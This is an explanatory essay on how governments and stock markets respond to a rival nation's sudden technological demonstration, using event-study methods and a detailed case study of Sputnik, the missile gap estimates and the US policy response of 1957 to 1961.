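# How governments and markets have reacted to sudden capability surprises from rival nations

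## What a capability surprise is and how to judge the reaction to one

A capability surprise is a public sign that a rival country can do something sooner or better than most outside observers expected. The standard example is the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik 1, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. In the 1980s Japanese firms overtook American ones in computer memory, and Japan's government set out to build a new generation of computers. China was the one surprised in 2016, when the Western program AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go, and again in 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2021 China tested a hypersonic weapon that traveled through orbit. Two Chinese companies, DeepSeek in January 2025 and Moonshot AI in July 2026, released AI models close to the best American ones. Each time, governments and investors had to choose a response before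 they could know how much had changed.

The real shift is the change in what the rival could do, judged by evidence that came out later. The reaction is what governments did afterwards and how prices moved. The two need separate measurements because a country can overreact to a stunt or miss a real change, so even a panic doesn't prove that there was a breakthrough.

Military planners use the word "surprise" a little differently. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have defined it as an event or capability that a force has not prepared for. Another National Academies report, on the US Army's research, describes it as a mismatch between what people expect and what they experience. If a government foresees a rival's capability but does not prepare for it, that capability is a surprise only under the first definition.

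### One demonstration, many copies, a lower price

A capability surprise can show that a rival has done something once. One satellite in orbit proves that a country has a rocket powerful enough to put it there. Outsiders learn much less about how many such rockets the country has, how often they fail, or whether they could hit a city with a warhead.

Deploying a capability in quantity takes factories, crews and usually years. Outsiders may overestimate a rival by seeing one test and imagining a whole arsenal. They may also underestimate it by assuming that it builds as slowly as they do, a mistake that the Defense Science Board (2009), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found among American planners. Its study of capability surprise lists rapid fielding of known technology as a separate route to surprise, along with new technology and new uses for old equipment.

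A capability surprise can also be about cost. The US Department of Defense's *Terms of Reference* (2008) for that study noted that many routes to surprise need no leading-edge science, and that some give the rival a significant cost advantage. The Board's example was the roadside bomb in Iraq, a cheap weapon that its makers adapted quickly and that had effects well beyond the battlefield. A fall in cost matters even if the best performance anywhere stays the same, because more people can afford the capability and sellers of the expensive version face cheaper competition. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reviews market commentary that attributed part of the fall in chip shares in January 2025 to DeepSeek's claim of cheap training rather than to its model's ability.

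### Who was surprised

The definition refers to "most outside observers" because somebody has often foreseen the event. The Defense Science Board reviewed more than half a century of events that had surprised the United States, and found this was true of nearly all eighteen entries on its list, which runs from Pearl Harbor to China's anti-satellite test. The Board called some of these "known" surprises, because the evidence was clear and the country failed to prepare. In the rest, the correct warning was among hundreds of others that looked just as plausible. The Board concluded that officials had lacked a way to decide which warnings to act on, and that a lack of imagination had rarely been the problem.

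An event can surprise the public without surprising specialists. Sputnik is the classic example. *Sputnik and US Intelligence*, by Ryan and Keeley, published in the CIA's own journal in 2017, shows that the agency had told the White House to expect a Soviet satellite by the end of 1957. An intelligence agency has an obvious interest in denying an intelligence failure, but the estimates the article cites date from before the launch. The article also distinguishes strategic warning, which is knowing that a rival plans to do something, from tactical warning, which is knowing when, and a government can have the first without the second.

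If government officials already expected the event, they learned little about the rival on the day it happened. The event did change public opinion, so a program that follows may be a response to voters more than to the rival.

### Measuring what governments do

The useful measures of a reaction are the money a legislature appropriates, the laws it passes, the agencies a government creates and the restrictions it imposes, and how soon each follows the surprise. Speeches and strategy papers count for less because they are easy to produce and bind nobody.

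How much a government spends in reaction to a surprise matters as much as how quickly it acts. When Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt in 1939 that Germany might build an atomic bomb, Roosevelt's first response, by the Defense Science Board's account, was to spend $6,000 a year on studying the problem. The country lost two years before it began a serious program. Anyone who counted official responses without looking at the sums would record 1939 as a prompt reaction. After Sputnik, by contrast, the National Science Foundation's funding tripled in a year, according to *The Sputnik vs. DeepSeek Moment*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution.

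Budgets also need a baseline. If an agency's spending had been growing by 10 percent a year, a rise of 12 percent after a surprise is a reaction of about two percentage points. Laws need a similar check, because a bill that sat in committee for years may pass within weeks of an alarming event. Political scientists use the term "policy window" for a short period in which an event makes it possible to adopt existing proposals. Fast passage may therefore mean that legislators understood the news quickly, or only that someone had already drafted the bill.

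### Measuring what markets do

Economists have a more exact tool for share prices, the event study, which compares a share's return around an event with the return expected without it. MacKinlay (1997), in *Event Studies in Economics and Finance*, sets out the usual procedure. The researcher first fixes the date of the event and an event window, the days over which to examine prices, and decides which firms to include. The researcher then chooses an estimation window, an earlier period of ordinary trading that is often the 120 trading days before the event window. The two windows are kept separate so that the event cannot distort the estimate of normal returns.

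Over the estimation window the researcher fits a straight line that relates the share's daily return to the return on the whole market. The slope of the line, beta, measures how strongly the share tends to move when the market moves. The intercept, alpha, is the share's expected return on a day when the market stands still. For each day of the event window the calculation is then:

abnormal return = actual return − [alpha + beta × market return]

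Larkmoor Devices, an invented chipmaker, has an alpha of 0.05 percent a day and a beta of 1.6. On Monday, news arrives of a rival country's breakthrough in chips. Larkmoor's shares drop 9 percent, then recover a little on Tuesday.

| Day | Market return | Expected return for Larkmoor | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | −1.5% | 0.05 + 1.6 × (−1.5) = −2.35% | −9.0% | −6.65% |
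| Tuesday | +0.5% | 0.05 + 1.6 × 0.5 = +0.85% | +3.0% | +2.15% |

A newspaper would report the full 9 percent fall. The event study attributes 2.35 points of it to the general fall in the market and the remaining 6.65 to the news about chips.

Whether 6.65 percent is large depends on how much Larkmoor's shares normally move. If its daily abnormal returns in the estimation window had a standard deviation of 2 points, Monday's figure is 3.3 standard deviations below zero, well past the 1.96 that researchers conventionally require before they rule out chance. If the researcher includes Tuesday, the two-day total is −4.5 percent and the two-day standard deviation is about 2.8 points (2 multiplied by the square root of 2). The result is then only 1.6 standard deviations below zero, short of the threshold, so extending the window by one day makes a clear effect doubtful.

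Subtracting the market's movement can also mislead. If the breakthrough itself pulled the market down on Monday, the formula removes part of the reaction it was supposed to measure. This is a serious risk when the firms most exposed to the news make up a large share of the index.

### Dates and other news

Ekkayokkaya et al. (2023), in *Event study methods in corporate governance studies*, advise researchers to use the day the market first learned the news and to keep the window as short as possible. This is easy for a merger announced at a known hour but harder for a technical achievement, which investors may need days to understand. DeepSeek published its R1 model on January 20, 2025, but prices moved mainly between January 24 and 27, after usage figures and outside analyses had circulated. A short window around the release date would have missed almost all of this movement. Taboga uses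 the later dates, following market commentary, and concedes that their exact boundaries are "somewhat arbitrary". This approach is somewhat circular, because a researcher who identifies the event by looking for days when prices fell is bound to find a fall, and no one has a good way around the problem.

Event studies also understate the effect of news that investors partly expected. If investors already thought the news 40 percent likely, prices had absorbed 40 percent of its effect, and only the other 60 percent appears on the day. MacKinlay gives regulation as the typical case where the method fails, because legislatures debate a new rule for months and share prices adjust gradually as it becomes more likely to pass. Event studies are therefore better at measuring how investors reacted to a surprise than how the government's response to it affected share prices.

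Confounders are other news in the same days that could explain the same price movement. The days around Kimi K3's release in July 2026 overlapped with an earnings season, a wider repricing of chip shares and renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. Taboga does not try to separate these influences and presents the price changes as plain returns, without even the market adjustment in the formula above. The true effect could be larger than such figures, since good news elsewhere may have hidden part of it.

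Studying many firms and many dates helps somewhat, because unrelated news tends to cancel out. *The Logic and Limits of Event Studies in Securities Fraud Litigation* explains that economists designed event studies for such samples. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski, 2026) pools a series of AI model releases. Around releases by leading developers, shares that usually rise with AI use beat those that do not by 1.7 percent over five days. Adjusting for the market and other well-known patterns in returns cut the gap nearly in half, to 0.9 percent, and weakened the statistical evidence for it.

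A capability surprise is usually a single event, so researchers cannot pool data from many events to measure its effect. Ten chipmakers whose shares fall on the same morning are not ten independent observations, because any other industry news that morning affected all of them. Brav and Heaton write in *Event Studies in Securities Litigation* that studies of one firm tend to exaggerate the effects they detect. Only a large price movement can be distinguished from ordinary fluctuations, and a movement is more likely to be large if unrelated bad news arrived on the same day.

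### What later evidence can establish

Even a perfect event study would measure only what investors believed about future profits. Measuring the real shift requires other evidence, and the kind of evidence depends on what the surprise was about.

For weapons, the best source is often intelligence reports written at the time and released decades later. The CIA, for instance, has declassified 59 documents on the early Sputniks and the Soviet missile program. Such papers show what one side believed, which may have been wrong, so they are most useful alongside counts of what the rival had actually built. Production figures serve the same purpose for commercial goods, where a country's share of world chip sales over ten years is better evidence than any prototype.

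Outsiders can check AI models more quickly, because they can run the same tests on all of them. For Kimi K3, Taboga relies on results from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which include the cost of running its whole set of tests on each model. That figure is a better guide to the cost of using a model than the advertised price, since some models use far more text than others to reach an answer. These tests cannot show what a model cost to train. Outsiders often have only the developer's word for that, even when the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters.

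Judging each case means comparing the reaction with the real shift and asking whether the reaction was the right size, whether it was aimed at the right thing, how fast it came, and whether it lasted.

The size of a reaction can be judged only roughly, as "far too large" or "about right", because there is no standard way to compare dollars appropriated with missiles built. A fair judgment also has to allow for what people could have known at the time. Heavy spending against a threat that turns out to be small may have been sensible insurance. A government can also spend the right amount on the wrong thing, for example by matching a rival's demonstration when what had changed was the rival's costs. Speed is easy to measure, but a faster reaction is not necessarily better, since the fastest reactions rest on the least information. Reactions also differ in how long they last. An agency may outlast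 the alarm that created it by half a century, while a share price may recover in a month. The recovery does not mean that selling was foolish, because other news will have arrived in the meantime.

### The phrase "Sputnik moment"

People often apply a label instead of answering these questions. A "Sputnik moment" is an event said to shock a country into a large technological effort. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen applied the phrase to R1 in January 2025 (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*). By June the phrase had become a category for possible future events as well. ChinaFile's *Is China About to Produce the Next ‘Sputnik Moment’?* (2025) put that question to seven contributors, with quantum computing, nuclear fusion and flying cars among the candidates. A year later, the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik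 moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) used the phrase in its headline about a way of distributing software.

Many analysts rejected the label "Sputnik moment" for R1. *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, took the model seriously but rejected the label. *What Would a ‘Sputnik Moment’ for US–China AI Competition Look Like?*, from the British defense institute RUSI, saw alarm but no turning point. Malik (2025) argued in *DeepSeek and the not so Sputnik moment* that the comparison revealed less about DeepSeek "than about American neuroses".

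Chinese state media object on other grounds. An article in China Daily conceded that the label might not be malicious and attributed it to the Western press's taste for drama. People's Daily Online's *Beyond Sputnik* (July 2026) was harsher, arguing that the phrase has "fixed Cold War connotations", so that anyone who uses it has already cast a technical advance as a shift in power and a reason for confrontation between blocs. The article proposed "DeepSeek Moment" instead, as a name for cheap technology that China shares with the world. That name is also a frame, one that flatters China, and it fits poorly with the article's own list of Chinese breakthroughs, which includes hypersonic systems.

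The complaint about the phrase "Sputnik moment" still has some force, whoever makes it. Sputnik became a byword because of what the United States did in the years that followed. Anyone who calls an event a Sputnik moment in the week it happens is predicting a similar reaction, and usually recommending one, before anyone has measured the shift.

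## Sputnik and the missile gap, 1957 to 1961

On the evening of October 4, 1957, guests at a Soviet embassy reception in Washington learned that Radio Moscow had announced a satellite in orbit. Many of America's top scientists were there, in town for a conference, and they congratulated their hosts. Sputnik 1 was a polished metal ball, 22 inches across and weighing 184 pounds, that held little besides a radio transmitter. President Dwight Eisenhower was at his farm in Gettysburg. His press secretary told reporters that the United States had never considered its satellite program a race and would not change its timetable. *Eisenhower for Our Time*, a 2024 book on his presidency, describes how far he had to retreat from that position over the next eleven months.

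### What the launch proved

The rocket that launched Sputnik, the R-7, was built as a weapon. According to NASA's history of its own origins, the Soviet government ordered it in May 1954 as its first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), able to carry a warhead between continents. It flew successfully in August 1957. Moscow announced the test, but some American officials did not believe the announcement. After Sputnik's launch on October 4, few people doubted it. The Engineer (1957), a British trade journal, called the satellite "menacing evidence" that the missile claim was true. Senator Richard Russell, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, said the Soviets now had "the ultimate weapon". The Guardian wrote that the Russians could build missiles to hit any target in the world, according to Air Force Magazine's *When Sputnik Shocked the World* (2007).

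They were right about the engines. A payload has to reach roughly 18,000 miles an hour to stay in orbit, and a warhead fired from Kazakhstan at Chicago needs somewhat less. The second satellite, launched on November 3 with a dog named Laika aboard, weighed 1,121 pounds. Lifting it took at least 500,000 pounds of thrust, enough to send an ICBM 5,000 miles. Deputy Secretary of Defense Donald Quarles had conceded at a National Security Council meeting on October 10 that Soviet rocketry was better than the United States had believed.

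Besides engines, a working weapon needs a warhead that can survive the fall back through the atmosphere and guidance accurate enough to land it near its target. A satellite does not have to come down intact, and it can miss its planned orbit by many miles and still be a success. In the August test, the R-7's dummy warhead had broken up on the way down. Soviet guidance lagged behind American guidance in 1957, and according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Soviet warheads were not yet small enough for the nose cone. No one could tell from one or two launches how many R-7s the Soviet Union had or planned to build.

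The size of the Soviet rocket misled people most. The Christian Science Monitor's *Made-in-U.S.S.R. 'Moon' Circles Earth* (1957) reported Washington's surprise that the satellite weighed more than eight times as much as the one America was planning. According to Erik Conway, a NASA historian interviewed in Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race* (2007), American engineers had better electronics and could make a light warhead, so they could manage with a smaller missile. Soviet engineers expected to need a warhead more than twice as heavy as Sputnik 2, and built a rocket to match. The rocket's size looked like a lead in weapons, but it partly compensated for weaker electronics and a heavier warhead. In space, the large rocket gave the Soviet Union a real advantage for several years, and a version of the R-7 carried the first human into orbit in April 1961.

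At his press conference on October 9, Eisenhower tried to separate the satellite from the missile, telling reporters that the two were "related only indirectly", according to the transcript kept by The American Presidency Project. This was true of the American programs, which the administration had deliberately kept apart, but not of the Soviet program, which his audience knew used one rocket for both purposes.

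### Two announced satellites and a useful precedent

Both countries had publicly promised satellites for the International Geophysical Year, a worldwide research effort that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. The United States announced its program first, in 1955, which helped the chief Soviet rocket designer, Sergei Korolev, win permission for his own. When his heavy scientific satellite fell behind schedule, Korolev switched to a simple one to beat the Americans, according to the American Physical Society's *October, 1957*. A Soviet document in the Wilson Center's archive shows that the commission in charge of testing the R-7 rocket chose this "simplest" satellite for the middle of October. Soviet scientists had announced the frequencies on which it would broadcast, according to the Current Intelligence Bulletin's *USSR Launches Earth Satellite*, which American intelligence officers prepared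 the night of the launch.

The CIA had also warned of a Soviet satellite, so the White House had little excuse for being surprised by one in 1957. Most Americans had assumed that the United States would launch first.

The United States could have launched a satellite before Sputnik. In 1954 Wernher von Braun, the German engineer who ran the Army's missile work, asked for $100,000 to start a satellite program and warned that coming second would hurt American prestige. American Heritage reports that the government turned him down. In September 1956 his Jupiter-C rocket rose 682 miles and came down 3,350 miles away. Officials had warned him not to put a satellite in the nose. Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told Eisenhower on October 8, 1957, that the Army's rocket could have orbited one "a year or more ago".

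The administration had instead given the job to Vanguard, a new rocket from the Naval Research Laboratory. A research rocket would let American scientists share their data with the world, and it would not take engineers away from missile work. There was also a legal reason to prefer a scientific satellite, because nobody had settled whether a satellite passing over a country violated its territory. The United States was flying U-2 spy planes over the Soviet Union at 70,000 feet, and Eisenhower admitted that he would treat such a flight over America as an act of war. The Air Force was developing a satellite that could replace the planes. A National Security Council paper of May 1955 had already listed the "freedom of space" among the things a small scientific satellite could help establish.

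Sputnik crossed dozens of borders and no government protested. According to NASA, Quarles told Eisenhower four days after the launch that the Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", and the President went on to ask about a reconnaissance satellite. Because Quarles spoke after the launch, his remark is weak evidence for some writers' suggestion that the administration meant to let Moscow go first. It shows officials finding a benefit in a race they had lost. Eisenhower also asked that day for a Jupiter-C to be made ready, which suggests he was not content with second place.

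### Wall Street in October

News of the launch came after the New York Stock Exchange had closed for the weekend, so investors could not trade on it there until Monday, October 7. The Dow Jones industrial average, an index of thirty large companies, fell 2 percent that day. Kline (2012), in the magazine Financial History, counts 182 companies whose shares hit new lows that Monday and none whose shares reached a high for the year. TIME reported that the exchange lost $8.7 billion over the week and that the worst day was Thursday, when the Dow fell 9.69 points. Prices kept falling for most of the month.

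| 1957 | Dow at the close | Change from October 4 |
|---|---|---|
| July peak | about 520 | |
| October 4 | 461.70 | |
| October 7 | 452.42 | −2.0% |
| October 11 | 441.16 | −4.4% |
| October 18 | 433.83 | −6.0% |
| October 21 | 423.06 | −8.4% |
| October 22 | 419.79 | −9.1% |
| October 25 | 435.15 | −5.8% |

Monday's fall was modest by the standards of the time. The broader Standard & Poor's index had lost 5.4 percent on the first trading day after North Korea invaded the South in 1950, and 6.6 percent on the Monday after Eisenhower's heart attack in 1955. A list of the index's fifty largest daily moves between 1946 and 1987, the smallest of which was 3.2 percent, includes neither October 7 nor that Thursday. The only day from that month on the list is October 23, when the index rose 4.5 percent.

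Aircraft stocks fell on October 7, though they might have been expected to rise because a frightened government buys missiles. Boeing lost 3.6 percent that day, according to figures in Financial History. Over the rest of the week, Boeing lost nearly 4 percent more and Grumman lost almost 10 percent, while the Dow slipped another 2.5 percent.

The pattern reversed the following week. Elmer Walzer (1957), financial editor of the news agency United Press, reported that aircraft shares, most of them in firms that made missiles or missile parts, outperformed the rest of the market in the week ending October 18. North American Aviation was the most heavily traded share on the exchange and rose, while the Dow fell 7.33 points. Investors may have needed a few days to work out which firms would get the contracts. They may also have been reacting to other news about these firms, whose prices swung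 widely on rumors from Washington. TIME's *1958 & Beyond* reported that while Congress considered one Air Force budget, North American fell from a high of 49⅞ to 31⅞ and General Dynamics rose to a record. Shares in rocket fuel makers had been rising for longer. TIME's *The Rocket's Red Glare* reported in 1957 that Thiokol's shares had tripled in a little over a year, so at least part of that boom came before Sputnik.

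Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the earth in April 1961 demonstrated Soviet ability much better than Sputnik had. Financial History reports that over the following days Boeing's shares gained just under 1 percent, Grumman's lost 2 percent and North American's gained 2 percent. By then investors took the Soviet lead in space for granted. This fits the rule that expected news moves prices less, although two events are too few to establish anything.

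### How much of the fall was Sputnik?

Share prices had been sliding since July, when the Dow came within a point of its record of 521.05. Weeks before the launch, TIME's *Knee Bends on Wall Street* described the decline as an orderly retreat. The Dow lost about 11 percent between its July peak and the launch on October 4, and 9 percent from then to its low on October 22. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, later concluded that one had begun in August 1957, before the launch.

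People on Wall Street at the time gave several explanations for the fall in stocks. Walzer blamed the decline in the week to October 18 on three statements by public figures: the president of the New York Federal Reserve Bank had ruled out easier credit, the secretary of state had warned Moscow over a crisis between Syria and Turkey, and Vice President Richard Nixon had said that military strength must come before tax cuts. TIME's *Historic Week* reported that brokers attributed the following Monday's plunge to the defense program, the Middle East and the fear that tight money would bring on a recession.

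Nobody can fully separate Sputnik's effect from the confounders. Nixon's statement, for example, was bad news about taxes, but he made it largely because of the satellite. The rebound is equally hard to attribute, since TIME credited it both to Eisenhower's decision to give speeches on American strength and to hints of a change at the Federal Reserve.

Other explanations are weaker. An influenza pandemic reached its autumn peak in the United States in October 1957 and kept many people from work, but neither Walzer nor TIME's account of the market mentions it. Eisenhower sent troops to Little Rock, Arkansas, on September 24 to enforce the integration of a high school. The crisis hurt his standing, but investors had more than a week to react to it before Sputnik's launch.

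The recession best explains the market's losses in the later months. The SEC's weekly index of 265 stocks, published in *Statistical Release No. 1502* (1957), reached its low for the year on December 20, about 20 percent below its high. Sputnik probably caused much of the 2 percent fall on October 7 and an unknown share of the losses that followed. The full 9 percent fall to October 22 is too large to attribute to it.

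### What the government did

At first Eisenhower did not want to change the American program. The president of the National Academy of Sciences, Detlev Bronk, advised him that the country could not do so "with every action by the Russians". But within five weeks of Sputnik's launch, Eisenhower was making concessions. On November 7 he announced a science adviser, James Killian of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and a single director for all missile development. The next day the Army's rocket team received public orders to launch a satellite.

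The urgency increased on December 6, 1957, when the Vanguard rocket rose a few feet and exploded in front of the press. The Army's Explorer 1 reached orbit on February 1, 1958, less than four months after Sputnik. The Army could move quickly because its rocket had existed since 1956. By the end of 1960, the United States had launched thirty-one satellites.

Most of the larger measures also had a history.

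| Measure | Date | What existed before October 4, 1957 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defense spending, about $2 billion | 1958 | A fast-growing missile program |
| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) | February 1958 | Separate space projects in each armed service |
| National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA) | Signed July 29, 1958 | A civilian aeronautics agency, founded in 1915 |
| National Defense Education Act | Signed September 2, 1958 | An administration plan to shift school aid toward mathematics and science |

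The $2 billion increased a military budget of roughly $40 billion by about 5 percent. Eisenhower considered the increase unnecessary and had told his advisers that he did not want to spend money to satisfy the public. He then did so under pressure from Congress, although he conceded less than his critics demanded.

The United States was already expanding its missile programs before Sputnik. American spending on missiles rose from $3 million in 1953 to $1.4 billion in 1957, according to *Eisenhower for Our Time*. The $3 million can cover only long-range ballistic missiles, because the Air Force was already devoting 4 percent of its aircraft procurement to missiles of all kinds in 1952. That share had risen to 12 percent by fiscal 1956, and the Air Force expected it to reach 20.3 percent in fiscal 1957, according to the Aerospace Industries Association. Atlas and Titan, the two American ICBMs,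 were in development, as was Polaris, a missile for submarines. The Navy gave Lockheed a $62 million contract for Polaris three weeks after Sputnik. TIME listed that contract and a run of missile tests as signs of a new urgency, but acknowledged that the weapons had been in design for many months. Von Braun blamed any American lag on the years from 1945 to 1951, when the country had hardly any ballistic missile program.

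ARPA was a newer agency, which Secretary of Defense Neil McElroy created to put all military space work in one place and end the rivalry among the services that many people blamed for losing the race. He also acted before Congress could. Senators had introduced bills to put the space program under the Atomic Energy Commission or a new Department of Science and Technology, and the Senate majority leader, Lyndon Johnson, had set up a space committee and made himself its chairman.

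Eisenhower at first opposed a civilian space agency. He saw space mainly as a place for reconnaissance satellites and told Republican leaders in February 1958, "I don't think we have an enemy on the moon!" Killian and the other science advisers changed his mind within a month. They proposed building the agency from the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, which had researched flight since 1915 and worked well with the military. Eisenhower sent the plan to Congress on April 2, and both houses passed the final version unanimously in under four months. NASA opened that October with the committee's 8,000 employees and a budget in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The money for the moon landings came after President John F. Kennedy set that goal in May 1961, and by the mid-1960s NASA was receiving more than $5 billion a year.

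The education act is the clearest example of a measure with origins before Sputnik. In 1956 and 1957, Eisenhower asked for federal money to build classrooms for baby boom children. Opponents of segregation attached amendments that would have denied the money to segregated schools, and the bills failed. Marion Folsom, the secretary of health, education and welfare, recalled that he and Eisenhower then looked for something Congress might accept, and settled on mathematics and science teaching before Sputnik was launched. The Eisenhower Library's list of documents shows that the cabinet took up science education on December 2. By then, Sputnik had created an opportunity to pass legislation.

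The administration's proposal would have cost $1.6 billion over four years. It included fellowships, teacher training, matching grants to states, language programs and ten thousand college scholarships a year. The House removed the scholarships and put their $120 million into low-interest student loans, which Eisenhower preferred. Sputnik got a federal education bill through a Congress that had rejected federal aid to schools for two years running, and it led legislators to accept a larger federal role than they otherwise would have, but it did not give the government the idea. The National Science Foundation's funding tripled after Sputnik, but Congress had already raised it from $16 million in fiscal 1956 to $40 million in fiscal 1957.

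### The missile gap as a forecast

Critics of the administration soon turned from the satellite to the "missile gap". They predicted that the Soviet Union would have far more ICBMs than the United States within a few years, and might then be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. Their prediction can be checked because they gave numbers and dates.

The first version of the missile gap claim came from a committee, led by the lawyer Rowan Gaither, that Eisenhower had appointed in April 1957 to review a $40 billion plan for fallout shelters. The committee went well beyond its instructions and studied the whole of American defense. Its report reached the National Security Council on November 7, four days after Sputnik 2. The committee assumed that the Soviets had already passed the United States in ICBM development, and warned that by 1959 they might be able to launch an ICBM attack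 to which American bombers would be "almost completely vulnerable". It wanted to raise the planned number of American ICBMs from 80 to 600, quadruple the number of medium-range missiles, and spend an extra $3 billion to $5 billion a year for five years, not counting shelters. The report was secret, but the Washington Post published a summary in December.

The historian David Snead has pointed out that the committee never asked how likely the Soviets were to risk an attack. Its date was also wrong, because the first operational R-7 base, at Plesetsk in northern Russia, was only coming into service at the end of 1959.

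The more careful forecasts were the National Intelligence Estimates, in which the CIA and the other intelligence agencies stated their joint view. The government has since declassified them.

| Estimate | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| August 1960 | 50 to 200 by mid-1961, depending on the agency |
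| June 1961 | 50 to 100 launchers already in place |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers in place |

Later evidence indicated that the operational force in 1961 consisted of four R-7 launchers at Plesetsk, plus the test pads in Kazakhstan that crews could have used in a war. The February 1960 estimate, made eighteen months ahead, was therefore at least thirty-five times too high. Even the Army and Navy's August 1960 figure of 50, the lowest given that month, was about twelve times too high.

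Every revision lowered the estimate of Soviet missiles. If forecasters use their evidence well, their next revision should be as likely to go up as down, so a run of cuts suggests that they are giving up an old belief too slowly. Some of the intelligence officers may have been waiting for proof that the missiles did not exist, which is much harder to get than proof that they did.

The forecast became a political issue well before anyone corrected it. Within a day or so of the launch, Senator Stuart Symington, a Democrat and former Air Force secretary, called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles. In January 1960 the defense secretary told Congress that the new, lower estimate was based on what the Soviets would probably build, while earlier ones were based on what they could build. Symington accused the administration of adjusting the intelligence to fit the budget.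 Kennedy had warned of the gap in the Senate in 1958 and made it a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. By the usual count, he won the popular vote by less than a fifth of a percentage point, so almost any issue could have decided the election, and no one can show that the missile gap did.

After Kennedy took office, his own officials contradicted the claim of a missile gap. In February 1961 Robert McNamara, the new defense secretary, told reporters in what he thought was a private briefing that there was no gap, or that any gap favored the United States. The White House disowned the remark. Kennedy then asked Congress for more Polaris submarines and faster production of Minuteman, a new ICBM. That October McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, stated American superiority in a public speech. The United States still went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles in the 1960s. Rivalry between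 the services, the wish for a force that could survive an attack, and ordinary politics all contributed to that number, but correcting the forecast did not reverse the buildup that the forecast had encouraged.

### Why the estimates were too high

The simplest cause of the overestimate of Soviet missiles was a lack of photographs. U-2 pilots flew over the Soviet Union only about two dozen times in four years and photographed narrow strips of the country. The flights ended when Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on May 1, 1960. Analysts could see the test range clearly and found no missile bases, but they could not rule out bases in areas the planes had not covered.

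American analysts did not know how many missiles the Soviet Union had, so they estimated how many it could build if its leaders made them a high priority. It had a proven rocket, the R-7, as well as large factories and an obvious motive. But Soviet leaders had decided to build very few R-7s. The missile used liquid oxygen, which boils off, so crews could not keep it fueled and needed many hours to prepare a launch. Each one also needed a huge pad above ground that an enemy could easily find and bomb. The leaders chose to wait for better missiles and meanwhile built shorter-range ones that could reach Europe.

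Eisenhower was making much the same choice. He wanted few of the first liquid-fueled American missiles because he knew that solid-fueled ones, which crews could keep ready in protected silos, would soon make them obsolete. The estimators assumed the Soviet Union had a crash program of the kind the United States had rejected for its own forces, for sound engineering reasons.

The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the mistake. Days after the launch he told the New York Times that only "technically ignorant people" could doubt his missile, and in 1959 he boasted that one factory produced 250 rockets a year with hydrogen warheads. The bluff worked because Sputnik had made him credible. Many Americans had scoffed when he announced an ICBM in August 1957, and Sputnik then showed that he had been telling the truth.

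The armed services also had money at stake. The Air Force, which operated the American ICBMs, gave the highest estimates of Soviet ICBM numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for funds, gave the lowest and were nearest the truth. Their accuracy doesn't make them better analysts, since low estimates also served their budget interests.

Satellite photographs ended the argument over the missile gap. In August 1960 the United States recovered the first film from Corona, a secret reconnaissance satellite. That mission photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined. Further missions over the next year covered most of the likely missile areas, and the September 1961 estimate of 10 to 25 launchers followed. The legal precedent that Quarles had welcomed in 1957 helped make the satellite flights possible.

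### The argument over Eisenhower's restraint

Historians mostly agree that Eisenhower was right about the missiles. Robert Divine judged in *The Sputnik Challenge* that time had justified Eisenhower's refusal of "hasty or extreme measures". *Eisenhower for Our Time* takes the same view and attributes his confidence to U-2 photographs showing that the Soviets were still testing missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them. This probably gives the photographs too much credit, since in December 1957 the agencies that studied them were still forecasting 500 Soviet missiles. The American bomber force, which Eisenhower could count, gave him better grounds for confidence. He told an audience in Oklahoma City that it would outweigh either side's missiles for some time. He also judged what Soviet leaders would be willing to risk, which the Gaither committee had failed to do.

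Divine criticizes Eisenhower for failing to convince the public that all was well. NASA's history likewise calls his failure to grasp the psychological side of the launch his greatest error. His October 9 press conference supports both criticisms. He said the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but also admitted that he wished the country were further ahead in missiles. He could have reassured the public by disclosing the spy flights, as CIA director Allen Dulles advised, but he refused in order to protect the flights.

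Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked over Sputnik and that politicians, journalists, defense contractors and scientists seeking grants produced the crisis. Surveys largely support him. The pollster Claude Robinson found that 95 percent of Americans had heard of Sputnik but 40 percent had dismissed it without serious thought. Some 80 percent believed that the United States was at least level with the Soviets or would soon catch up. A University of Michigan survey described in RussianSpaceWeb's *Sputnik aftermath* found that just after the launch, 26 percent rated Russian science above American science. TIME's correspondents in 33 cities reported interest and some soul-searching but no panic. Sales of satellite toys at Macy's in New York rose by a thousand percent, which is hard to reconcile with widespread terror.

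Eisenhower's approval rating in Gallup's polls fell from 79 percent in January 1957 to 57 percent in November. But the recession and the Little Rock school integration crisis happened in the same months. Robinson concluded that the drop came in the summer, before Sputnik, and that the launch added nothing to it.

If Mieczkowski is right, Eisenhower underestimated Congress and the press more than he misread the public, and better speeches might not have helped much. Revealing the U-2 probably would not have ended the missile gap debate either. The flights became public in May 1960, and Kennedy still campaigned on the gap until November. The photographs available by then could not disprove it.

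Some scholars accept that the alarm was exaggerated but argue that it benefited the United States. Kline credits Sputnik with a large and lasting federal role in higher education and research. *Evaluation of research and evolution of science indicators* (2009) describes a "far-reaching reorganization of the American research system" and names ARPA and NASA as its main products. ARPA later paid for the computer network from which the internet grew. Conway argues that astronomers also benefited, because civilian space science gave them access to military technology such as sensitive infrared detectors.

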